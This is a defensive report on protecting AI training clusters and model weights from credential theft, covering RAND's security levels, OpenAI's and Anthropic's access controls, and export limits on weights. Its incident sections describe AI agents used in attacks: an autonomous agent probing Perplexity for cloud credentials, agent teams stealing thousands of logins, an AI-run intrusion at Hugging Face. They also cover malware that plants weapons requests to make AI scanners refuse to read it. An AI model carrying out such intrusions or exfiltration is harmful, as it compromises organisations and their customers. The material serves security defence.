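# Access control, multi-factor authentication and credential theft in AI training infrastructure

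## What is being protected, from whom, and with which controls?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may use a system and what they may do there. In AI training, the systems are large clusters of specialised chips and the code, data and models stored alongside them. Researchers at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, reach these clusters over a network by presenting a *credential*. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a certificate. The computer usually cannot distinguish a credential's owner from someone who has copied it, so whoever steals one can act as its owner.

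### A training run from laptop to checkpoint

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides a supercomputer into four zones: an access zone where people log in, a management zone that administers the machine, a computing zone and a data storage zone. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, applies the same zones to AI data centres. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) outlines how OpenAI protects its research clusters. The following route combines these accounts and fills the gaps with common industry practice.

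A researcher opens a work application on her laptop, and it sends her to the *identity provider*, the central service that logs people in and confirms their identity to other systems. OpenAI uses Microsoft's Entra ID for this. She types a password and touches a security key, a small device that signs login challenges. The identity provider checks both to establish who she is, which is called *authentication*. It then issues a *session token*, a piece of data that her browser sends with each later request so that she doesn't have to log in again. The token is also a credential, and a thief who copies it can often use it while it is valid. Her traffic enters the research network through an encrypted connection (a VPN), which commonly checks a certificate on the laptop first.

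Next she changes the training code. Her laptop identifies her to the code repository with an access token or an SSH key, a pair of cryptographic keys whose private half is normally stored on the laptop. An automated pipeline then builds and tests the change. The pipeline has its own secrets, which it needs to install software on other machines. Anyone who can alter what the pipeline runs may be able to use them. OpenAI therefore restricts who can create or trigger the pipelines for its infrastructure, and requires more than one person to approve a merge into the branch it deploys from.

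To start the run, she submits a job to the scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines. This is usually Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, or Kubernetes, which comes from cloud computing. With Slurm, she first connects to a login node, typically using another SSH key. With Kubernetes, her laptop typically sends a token to the cluster's control interface. The cluster then handles *authorisation*, which means deciding what an authenticated person or program may do. Kubernetes checks her role against a set of rules, which might let her start jobs for her own team but not read another team's secrets. The scheduler is a sensitive target because it acts on behalf of all its users. Guo and colleagues class such processes as privileged and warn that an attacker who compromises one can gain permissions well beyond an ordinary user's.

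The job now runs for weeks or months without the researcher on the GPU nodes, the servers that hold the chips. On Kubernetes it runs under a *service account*, an identity for a program rather than a person. When the job needs another batch of training data, it presents the service account's token, or a storage key, to the data store, with nobody there to touch a security key. OpenAI keeps such credentials in key management services and limits which users and workloads can retrieve them.

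On many supercomputers, the file system relies on the operating system of each connected node to enforce permissions, so the effective credential is the user identity that the node reports. Guo and colleagues point out that a rogue machine that attaches to such a file system has complete control of the data on it. Depending on configuration, administrator rights on one compute node may also give administrator rights on every system in the cluster.

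The job regularly writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the current weights, so that a hardware failure does not lose the whole run. It does this often because hardware failures are frequent. Guo and Tomlinson describe them as daily and sometimes hourly in the largest data centres. The service account needs permission to write the checkpoint files, and a researcher needs separate permission to open them. At OpenAI in June 2024, the researcher's permission required approval from more than one person and expired after a set period unless renewed.

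In this sequence, the researcher may prove her identity manually only at the first login. The later steps can use keys and tokens stored on a machine, where a thief can look for them.

### What a thief gains from each asset

The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), they are stored in one or more files and embody the algorithms, data and computing power that went into them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard framework on the subject, by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

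Copying a frontier model's weights spares a thief from having to obtain the chips, data and methods needed to rebuild it. The thief needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot revoke the copy as it could a stolen key. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

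OpenAI argues that model weights cannot be kept offline, because customers must be able to query the model, researchers must be able to train it, and the weights have to be decrypted before anyone can use them. Other digital secrets of comparable value can stay offline. Root certificate authorities can permanently isolate the master keys for web encryption from the internet, and cryptocurrency owners can do the same with their keys by using "cold wallets".

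Frontier weights take up terabytes, which RAND expects to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. This advantage is probably smaller inside a training cluster, where jobs routinely write very large checkpoints and where, as Guo and Tomlinson note, data can leave quickly. RAND's more useful observation for access control is that most uses of a model do not require free access to read the full weights. A developer can let a researcher run experiments through a restricted interface without letting her copy the weights.

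Unreleased code and methods can improve every model a thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one working model, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the 2024 framework to research know-how, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made any language model it trained much more usable. The report also cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

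Methods are also harder to secure than weights because they exist in source code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some are short enough to pass on in a conversation. Strict controls on the weight store do not protect a method that a thief can read through an ordinary researcher's login to the repository or the document server.

Training data is a less exclusive asset, since developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND observes. The loss is greater when a developer has spent heavily on collecting, cleaning and documenting a dataset, which Guo and Tomlinson count among the major investments in AI development, or when the data includes legally protected personal information. An attacker with a credential that permits writing as well as reading can also poison the data, altering training examples so that the model learns something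 its developer did not intend.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay on defending American AI against hostile states, lists malicious modification and sabotage as threats alongside theft. A foreign government might plant a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime. Nevo argues that such tampering would not reduce the developer's peacetime profits, so commercial interest alone gives the company too little reason to guard against it.

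Stopping a run takes less skill. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a single node failure can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks, and someone with sufficient rights over the scheduler could cancel the job. Checkpoints limit the damage to the work done since the last save, unless the same stolen credential also lets the intruder delete them.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

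The protection these assets need depends on who is trying to reach them. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The figures for people, time and money describe one operation against one target.

| Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
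| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart criminal syndicates or insiders |
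| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

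RAND built the levels from interviews with about 30 experts and a list of 38 methods of stealing weights. The experts helped score how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND then generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks, and adjusted the results in further consultation. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard.

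The lower levels of the scale are better supported than the upper ones. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from SL3's measures being enough against everybody to no system being able to seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

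RAND includes insiders in its threat model only from SL3. It explicitly leaves them out of SL2, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It groups a disgruntled employee with a ten-person criminal gang because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters a good deal for credential theft. A thief who logs in with an employee's credentials has that employee's access, and RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them. A developer at SL2 has taken steps to keep such a thief from logging in, but has done much less to contain one who succeeds. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because the agents act autonomously inside the data centre.

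Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated two kinds of attack, using exposed credentials and tricking staff into giving access away, as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. These 2026 findings complicate the ranking of attacks by how well funded an attacker must be.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused hacking exercises that human participants had attempted with the help of 2025 chatbots. The participants had almost never solved the harder exercises, even with eight hours to work. In 2026 Anthropic's agent Claude Code, given simple instructions that required no security knowledge, solved each exercise in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The exercises had no active defenders,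 so the result does not show that an amateur could get past a staffed security team, and defenders have AI too. But an attacker with OC1's budget can now attempt attacks that RAND's thresholds, set in 2024, reserve for OC2 or above.

A developer can use several layers of control against these attackers. Permission rules determine what each login can access. Identity checks, especially multi-factor authentication, are meant to make a stolen password useless on its own. Detection means looking for signs that an unauthorized person has a credential, so that the developer can cancel it. Lockout blocks or slows repeated failed logins, but can also shut out the account's real owner. Recovery gets staff and training runs working again after a lockout, an outage or an emergency cancellation of credentials. Strong controls in one place do not make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of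 a system that is secure except that a second, less protected copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

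## How are credentials stolen?

A thief can get a credential by deceiving the person who holds it or by copying it from a machine or file where someone left it. Deception mostly yields passwords and session tokens, which give access to people's accounts. Copying also yields the keys and service account tokens that programs use. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two different kinds of proof at login, such as a password and a physical device, but it does little to protect the credentials that programs use.

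### Deceiving people

In *phishing*, the attacker sends a message with a link to a fake login page and records the password the victim types there. This defeats any system that asks only for a password, however long or random it is. A password manager gives some protection, since it normally fills in a password only at the address where the user saved it.

If the real site also requires a one-time code, a stolen password is not enough. Attackers get around this with a fake login page that relays whatever the victim types, including the code, to the real site and sends the site's replies back to her. When the login succeeds, the real site issues a session token, and the attacker's server copies it as it passes through. The victim may see nothing unusual. This method defeats codes sent by text message, codes from an app and approval prompts on a phone. Security keys resist it because a key's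 response is valid only for the address the browser is actually visiting.

Attackers can also get past approval prompts without copying the second factor. An attacker who already has a password can trigger one prompt after another until the account's owner taps "approve", by mistake or to make the prompts stop. Uber reported in 2022 that an attacker entered a contractor's account after the contractor had refused several requests and then accepted one. The company thought the attacker had probably bought the password from criminals, after malware infected the contractor's personal device.

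A help desk can bypass all of these checks because it helps staff who have lost a password or a device. The attacker phones, pretends to be an employee and asks for a reset. If the agent agrees, the attacker gets a new password and often has his own phone registered as the second factor. This works even if the employee had been using a security key. Clorox, a US maker of household products, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that agents at its help desk contractor, Cognizant, had reset passwords and MFA for a caller in 2023 without checking the caller's identity. Cognizant denies responsibility.

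### Copying from laptops, code and packages

A researcher's laptop typically holds saved passwords, browser session tokens and private SSH keys. Criminals use malware called infostealers to collect all of these at once. A copied session token lets them bypass MFA of any strength, because the owner has already completed the login.

In December 2022, malware stole a session token from the laptop of an engineer at CircleCI, a company that runs automated build pipelines for software developers. The token came from a session the engineer had already authenticated with MFA, and the company's antivirus software missed the malware. Because the engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, the intruder could create them too, and went on to steal keys and tokens that customers had stored for their pipelines. CircleCI had to ask all its customers to replace their secrets.

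Stolen passwords can keep working for years. In 2024, attackers used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a cloud data company. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that infostealers had collected some of the passwords as early as 2020. The affected accounts did not require MFA.

Developers also leave credentials in files they later publish. Often someone has pasted a key into a script for a quick experiment. Deleting the key from the current version doesn't remove it from the repository's history. Such a key usually works without a second factor, so only its permissions and expiry date limit its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) mentions an attacker who found an exposed GitHub access token in April 2026 and used it to start high-performance GPU machines at the owner's expense.

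Public datasets can leak credentials through the link used to share them or through the data itself. In 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found that AI researchers at Microsoft had published training data through a link containing a token that opened the whole storage account, not just the dataset. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' workstations with passwords and private keys. The token also allowed writing, so a stranger could have altered the files that other people were downloading. In 2025 Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked secrets, reported almost 12,000 working keys and passwords in one edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models.

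Attackers can use malicious software packages to steal credentials from machines they could not log in to. Training code depends on many packages from public libraries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). An attacker who takes over a package, or publishes a convincing imitation, can add code that searches for keys on each machine where the package is installed. The victim installs the package voluntarily and it runs with the victim's permissions, so login checks and firewalls don't stop it from starting. It can read the owner's SSH keys on a laptop, the pipeline's secrets in a build pipeline, or the service account's token in a training job.

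A criminal group known as TeamPCP has specialised in packages that AI developers use. In March 2026 it poisoned LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many AI providers and so tends to hold keys for several of them. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of Google's research, the group has since compromised packages on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub on a large scale, and has put malicious code into repositories that AI coding assistants copy. Its credential stealer hides files where developers rarely look, in the settings folders of the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. Some malware samples also contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons, which Google thinks were meant to make AI-based security scanners refuse to read the file.

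Reading a package's public source code is not a reliable defence. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes a package for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that took users' login tokens for about a month. The code that sent the tokens out was only in the version published on npm. Two mobile apps with more than 60,000 installations between them fetched the newest version, so they delivered the malicious code as soon as it appeared. The package's author denied sharing any credentials with third parties.

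Attackers can sometimes steal credentials when a developer simply opens a repository. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, showed in *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* that a hostile repository opened in Claude Code could run commands on a developer's machine and steal their Anthropic key. Anthropic fixed the flaws before the researchers published.

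### The supercomputer thefts of 2020

Large shared clusters suffered a wave of credential theft well before the AI boom. On 11 May 2020 the administrators of ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, closed it to users because intruders had exploited its login nodes. The same day, the bwHPC network in the German state of Baden-Württemberg took several clusters offline. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, the Jülich research centre and the Swiss national centre, CSCS, cut off outside access over the following days.

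EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, published notices about two series of attacks in which intruders used stolen SSH credentials to move from one centre to the next. EGI knew of victims in China, Europe and North America. In one series, the intruders used the machines to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, and in at least one case they mined only at night to avoid notice. EGI could not say what the purpose of the other series was, or whether the same group carried out both.

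The thefts probably spread more easily because many scientists have accounts at several centres and connect to one from another. The private key for the second centre may therefore be stored at the first, where anyone who gains administrator rights on a login node can read the key files of everybody who uses it. The attacker can then log in to the next centre with a real user's valid key, often from the network of a partner institution. This defeats both authentication by key alone and firewall rules that trust partner institutions.

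ARCHER's administrators cancelled every existing password and SSH key. When the machine reopened, users needed both a new key with a passphrase and a new password. Requiring both stops a thief who has only a copied key file, but may not stop one who controls a login node and can record what users type.

A frontier AI developer employs most of its cluster's users and can require them to connect from laptops it manages, which a national computing centre with thousands of outside users can't easily do. But researchers at AI companies also share login nodes and keep keys on them, and a company that rents its machines depends on the provider's security as well as its own.

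### Fireworks, OpenCode and Perplexity

Fireworks, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two intrusions in October 2026. In the first, discovered on 6 October, Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a well-known criminal group took account and billing information, along with secrets that give people or programs access to systems. Greig does not report how the group got in, so the article cannot be used to identify which control failed.

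The second intrusion is more relevant to training infrastructure. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they reached those machines through the provider and ran their own workload. They gained access to internal data, invoices, datasets and other AI-related data. It is not clear from Fireworks' statement whether they used a stolen credential at the provider. Either way, strong MFA on Fireworks' own logins might not have kept them out, because a provider can have its own way into the machines it hosts.

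Many AI companies rent chips from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis published an article titled *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* and released a free tool that checks Slurm and Kubernetes clusters for outdated software with known flaws.

The Fireworks breaches also affected the company's customers. Notion, which makes workplace software, had used Fireworks for a feature that analysed customers' use of AI. Notion disconnected its systems after Fireworks notified it on 2 November. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed data belonging to Notion's customers.

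The OpenCode incident, also in October, involved keys that customers had entrusted to a supplier. OpenCode makes a coding agent and an optional hosted service, Console. A team can save its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console so that members can use the models without seeing it. An intruder reached an old OpenCode system on the night of 16 October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026), the company emailed the 1.4% of Console users affected and told them to revoke their keys. Keys that users saved only on their own machines were not at risk.

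Console keeps the key away from individual team members, which is good practice, but it also stores many customers' keys in one place. Anyone who copies a key can use it directly with the AI provider, where OpenCode's spending limits don't apply. Deleting the key from Console doesn't cancel it. Several users reported charges they did not recognise, including one for $1,700. OpenCode said only that keys "may have been exposed", and did not confirm that anyone had copied or used them.

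OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack" but did not explain the connection. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic said in September that laboratories running distillation campaigns reach its models partly through stolen API keys. A stolen customer key can therefore help a rival copy some of a model's abilities, even though it gives no access to the weights.

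The attack on Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, failed. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent two weeks in late October and early November looking for cloud credentials to access two of the newest frontier models through Bedrock, Amazon's AI model service. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. When Perplexity's limits slowed one account, the agent signed up for another. It used more than 40 accounts and roughly 290 intermediary addresses, so no single account revealed the whole attack.

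The agent guessed thousands of places where a configuration file might hold a password. It also tried to make Perplexity's servers visit an internal address that issues temporary credentials to cloud machines. It disguised the address in several ways, including with a web domain that pointed to a harmless address when first checked and to an internal one a moment later. Perplexity's software checked the destination as it connected, and the company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said every attempt failed.

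Investigators later found the attacker's server, which held more than 10,000 files on this and other targets. According to *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026), the attacker stole secrets from two other companies, which the reports do not name.

The OpenCode and Perplexity cases both involve access to models that someone else pays for. Google's investigators call this kind of theft "LLMjacking". Greig reports that in incidents they handled in 2026, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and pass the access to others who resell it. A thief who wants only free use of a model could therefore plausibly end up selling a developer's credential to a buyer who wants code or weights, though there is no evidence of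 this in these incidents.

More suppliers reported breaches in the same weeks. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) links the trend to the theft of AI access tokens and attackers' use of AI tools.

### How automation has changed scale and speed

Between 9 and 19 November 2026, a single campaign stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 servers. The security company CloudSEK, which describes the campaign in *React2Keys*, recovered the attacker's records, including a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data, and linked the thefts to more than 400 organisations. The credentials included cloud keys, AI provider keys and database passwords, which are mostly used by programs, although *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to them all as logins.

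IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into servers through React2Shell, a flaw in widely used website software that lets an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The attacker found targets through public logs of new certificates, which websites need for encryption. The attacker's software read six of these logs every three minutes, so it could probe a new server within minutes of its going online. Once inside, it searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, passwords in configuration files and Kubernetes service account tokens, which training jobs also use.

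It then tested the credentials and ranked them by estimated value. It used some of the stolen cloud accounts to scan for more victims, so the account owners paid part of the operation's cost. In one case, a single credential for a secrets manager, the central store where an organisation keeps its keys, was enough to extract everything in the store. Keeping keys in a secrets manager is better than scattering them through code, but the credential that opens it needs at least as much protection as everything inside.

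Installing the React2Shell update would have prevented these thefts, but MFA for staff would not have, because the attacker never needed to log in as a person. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) notes that the US government's cybersecurity agency had listed React2Shell as a flaw under active attack in December 2025. The victims had therefore left their servers unpatched for most of a year. Updating a server after a theft fixes the flaw, but the stolen keys still work. The attacker also added its own SSH key to servers it had entered, which let it return after the update.

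At least two other automated operations used the same flaw. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* reports that one compromised at least 766 servers. The operator of the other used Claude Code to build and troubleshoot its collection system. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* reports that keys for AI providers were the largest category the system collected.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) describes an even faster case. An attacker who had broken into one organisation's cloud account used a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to set up a team of AI agents there. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker planned, built and ran the operation in under six hours and took thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. The agents fixed technical problems and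 changed network addresses without a human operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses.

A person still chose the goal and made the first break-in. In the same report, which covered activity from April to June, Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks used against real targets. But in July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had carried out an intrusion into its systems from start to finish. By November, Google had titled the report's next edition *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

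Automation lets an attacker try a known weakness almost everywhere at once and use what it finds before a security team has started its working day, but it has not made every defence obsolete. The React2Shell campaigns succeeded against software for which a fix was available, and the agent that attacked Perplexity failed for two weeks to get past a check that worked. However, a developer with thousands of servers has to get such checks right on all of them.

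### Evidence from frontier developers

Most of this evidence comes from companies that do not build the most capable models, such as Fireworks, OpenCode and Perplexity. Applying their experience to frontier developers is a reasonable inference because frontier developers also use SSH keys, public packages, cloud providers and contractors. However, frontier developers probably have stronger defences, and attackers with more resources have reason to target them.

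The public cases at frontier developers are fewer and mostly less severe. Besides Microsoft's storage token, the clearest case involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where an employee published an API key on GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, warned the employee at the beginning of March, but the key still worked at the end of April. Anyone with the key could send questions to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of them unreleased. This is much less serious than copying the models' weights, but MFA would not have limited the key's use.

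The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The case confirms that research methods can leak through chat messages. The newspaper did not report how the hacker got in, so it is unclear whether a stolen credential was involved.

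SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant handled several extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers stole source code, prompts and proprietary models from technology, healthcare and media companies. One group stole drug research and a model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish them unless the company paid.

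## Who may use a cluster, a repository or a store of weights?

A stolen credential gives a thief only the access its owner has at the time. Developers can therefore limit the damage by giving each account few permissions, letting those permissions expire, and requiring a second person's consent for the most sensitive actions. The same limits constrain employees who misuse their own accounts, which login checks can't prevent.

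### Roles and least privilege

A company with thousands of employees can't sensibly set permissions person by person and file by file. Most systems use *role-based access control*, in which an administrator defines a role as a set of permitted actions on certain resources, then assigns people to it. A role for a training team might let its members start jobs and read logs in the team's part of the cluster. When someone changes teams, the administrator replaces her old role with a new one.

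*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. How much protection this gives depends on how narrowly the roles are defined. At SL1, RAND asks for only a small number of roles, such as engineering, human resources and IT, so a thief with any engineer's login could use everything that engineers use. At SL2, the security team tracks which people, devices and programs can reach each resource, and frequently removes permissions they no longer need. The team has to keep doing this because people gain permissions as they move between projects and seldom ask to have the old ones removed.

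After Kubernetes checks the researcher's role, an *admission controller* inspects the job itself and rejects it if it breaks a rule, for example by asking for administrator rights over the machine it will run on. OpenAI used both checks on its research clusters in 2024. Its network rules also let jobs contact only approved outside addresses, so an intruder who could read a file would still have needed a way to send it out.

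A role can grant more access than it appears to. In Kubernetes, a person who can start jobs in a *namespace*, a named section of the cluster, can generally run them under any service account there and so use that account's permissions. A complete list of the people who can read a checkpoint therefore includes everyone who can start a job that reads it.

### One request to read a checkpoint

OpenAI's June 2024 account of its research clusters describes the fullest design a frontier developer has published. The design centred on AccessManager, a service OpenAI built to handle employees' requests for permissions. A policy for each resource determined who could approve access and how strict the approval process was. The example below follows that outline, with invented details and some common industry practice.

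A researcher wants to read a checkpoint because the model's test scores dropped halfway through a run, but she has no standing permission to open it. She searches AccessManager for the run's storage, and the service suggests a role that would give her access. OpenAI used GPT-4 to make these suggestions, hoping that people who could easily find a narrow role would stop relying on broad ones. Because the model could suggest the wrong role, the person requesting access had to check the suggestion, and approvers checked it again for sensitive resources.

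She asks for eight hours of read access to this run's checkpoints and gives her reason. AccessManager passes the request to at least two approvers, because the storage contains weights. They should check that she works on this run and that a narrower permission would not be enough. If the request seems odd, they should phone her instead of replying to it, since a thief with her session token could have sent it.

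Once they consent, the storage service accepts read requests from her account, but still refuses attempts to change or delete the files. After eight hours the grant expires, and nobody has to remember to remove it. The log might contain these entries:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:10 | Researcher requests read access to one run's checkpoints for eight hours, to investigate falling test scores |
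| 09:25 | An approver from her team consents |
| 10:05 | An approver from the security team consents; the grant begins |
| 10:20 | Researcher's account reads one checkpoint |
| 18:05 | The grant expires |
| 18:40 | Researcher's account tries to read another checkpoint; the storage service refuses |

The refused attempt could come from a script she forgot to stop, or from somebody else using her account. An investigator can tell which only if nobody has altered the log. RAND's SL2 therefore calls for a log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones.

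If the researcher needs access to the checkpoints for eight hours a month and gets it only through temporary grants, her account can open them about 1% of the time. A thief who tries her credential at a random moment will probably fail to open them, but one who waits in her account can use the next grant she obtains, or request one in her name. If the storage service relies on a token that it issued during the grant, that token may keep working after the grant ends, until the token itself expires, commonly about an hour later. The grant's expiry also does not remove copies the researcher has already made.

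Developers commonly write network rules and permissions as code, so anyone who could change that code without a second person's approval could give themselves access. This is a good reason for OpenAI's rule, described earlier, that more than one person must approve changes to its infrastructure code. OpenAI's build pipeline also enforced the expected configuration whenever the infrastructure changed, usually several times a day, so an unapproved manual change would probably not have lasted long. RAND warns developers to look for ways around approval rules, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the files behind the review tool.

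OpenAI allowed exceptions, with other controls to compensate, because research sometimes needs infrastructure that the standard rules forbid. It did not publish how many it granted.

The 2024 design ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A more recent OpenAI job advertisement, for a security engineer, refers to the company's "multi-cloud infrastructure", and another, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes a team that builds access systems to protect weights across several cloud environments. Using several clouds makes least privilege harder to maintain, because each provider has its own roles and logs, and a person with narrow permissions in one cloud may have broad permissions in another. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI still uses AccessManager or the same approval rules.

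### Anthropic's case for two-party control

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends "two-party control", also called multi-party authorisation, for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Under this arrangement, nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason, and receives it for a limited time.

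Anthropic's argument for two-party control rests mainly on precedent. The most secure vaults require two people with two keys, and manufacturing, food safety, medical devices and finance have comparable review rules. Large technology companies already use two-party control against both advanced attackers and their own insiders, and Anthropic thinks even small AI companies can do the same. Under two-party control, an attacker who has stolen one credential or bribed one employee must still deceive or compromise somebody else.

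Anthropic does not measure how often an approver catches a bad request. Researchers probably make more varied requests than people who open bank vaults, so an approver is less likely to notice a strange one. An approver who receives dozens of requests a day may also start accepting them automatically, as some people do with login prompts on their phones. Two-party control therefore probably works best for rare actions, with an approver who understands the work.

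The two approvals also have to be independent of each other. An intruder with administrator rights over the identity provider might be able to act as both requester and approver, and so could a thief who had infected the laptops of two close colleagues. Requiring an approver from another team makes this harder, but it tends to make the wait longer.

When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. The controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's report on these protections also lists "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave a system. These limits help because approval alone does not control what a person does with the weights once she can read them.

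### Using weights without reading them

Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, even authorised users cannot read weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it. They have to work through an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND offers three alternatives.

A developer can provide a small set of functions that its security team has certified as hard to misuse. For ordinary use of the model, a function can accept and return text. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, requires more. RAND suggests two functions that let a researcher do this without seeing the weights. The first runs the model forwards, taking numerical inputs and returning the results from the model's last layer. The researcher works out how changes in those results would affect the model's error. She sends these figures, called gradients, to the second function, which works backwards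 through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs.

Such functions are difficult to certify. Even if a function returns only one weight at a time, a user can call it repeatedly until she has them all. RAND also warns against letting engineers run the model with any loss function they like. A loss function is the formula that scores a model's errors, and an engineer could easily design one whose scores reveal the weights.

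A lab can also let researchers run any code they want on a server that holds the weights, but limit how much data leaves it. In RAND's example, one connection only takes in code and data, and another sends out results at up to 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. RAND reasons that a person can read at most about 100 bits of information a second. The limit is nearly nine times that rate, so it should rarely slow down a single researcher who exports only what she intends to read.

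For the most flexible work, engineers can use a computer or network with no outside connections. They can read the weights freely there, but security measures keep electronic devices from entering or leaving the room, so engineers can take out only what they can remember or write on paper. RAND considers this promising, but more expensive and harder to scale.

Many current workflows do not fit any of these interfaces. RAND says popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) gives users full access to the weights. To reach SL3, a developer would have to adapt these tools or confine them to the isolated network. A developer sometimes needs another complete copy of the weights, for instance to set up a new data centre. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy.

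### How long would copying take?

RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 gigabyte of output a month to use as she wishes. Suppose the weights take up *S* gigabytes, a thief needs a fraction *f* of them, and the thief controls *n* accounts that can each export *q* gigabytes a month. Copying then takes

*f* × *S* ÷ (*n* × *q*) months.

One account would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to copy a 1-terabyte model. RAND suggests a hard limit, for example 50, on the number of accounts with a quota. If all 50 owners colluded, or one intruder controlled all the accounts, copying would take 20 months.

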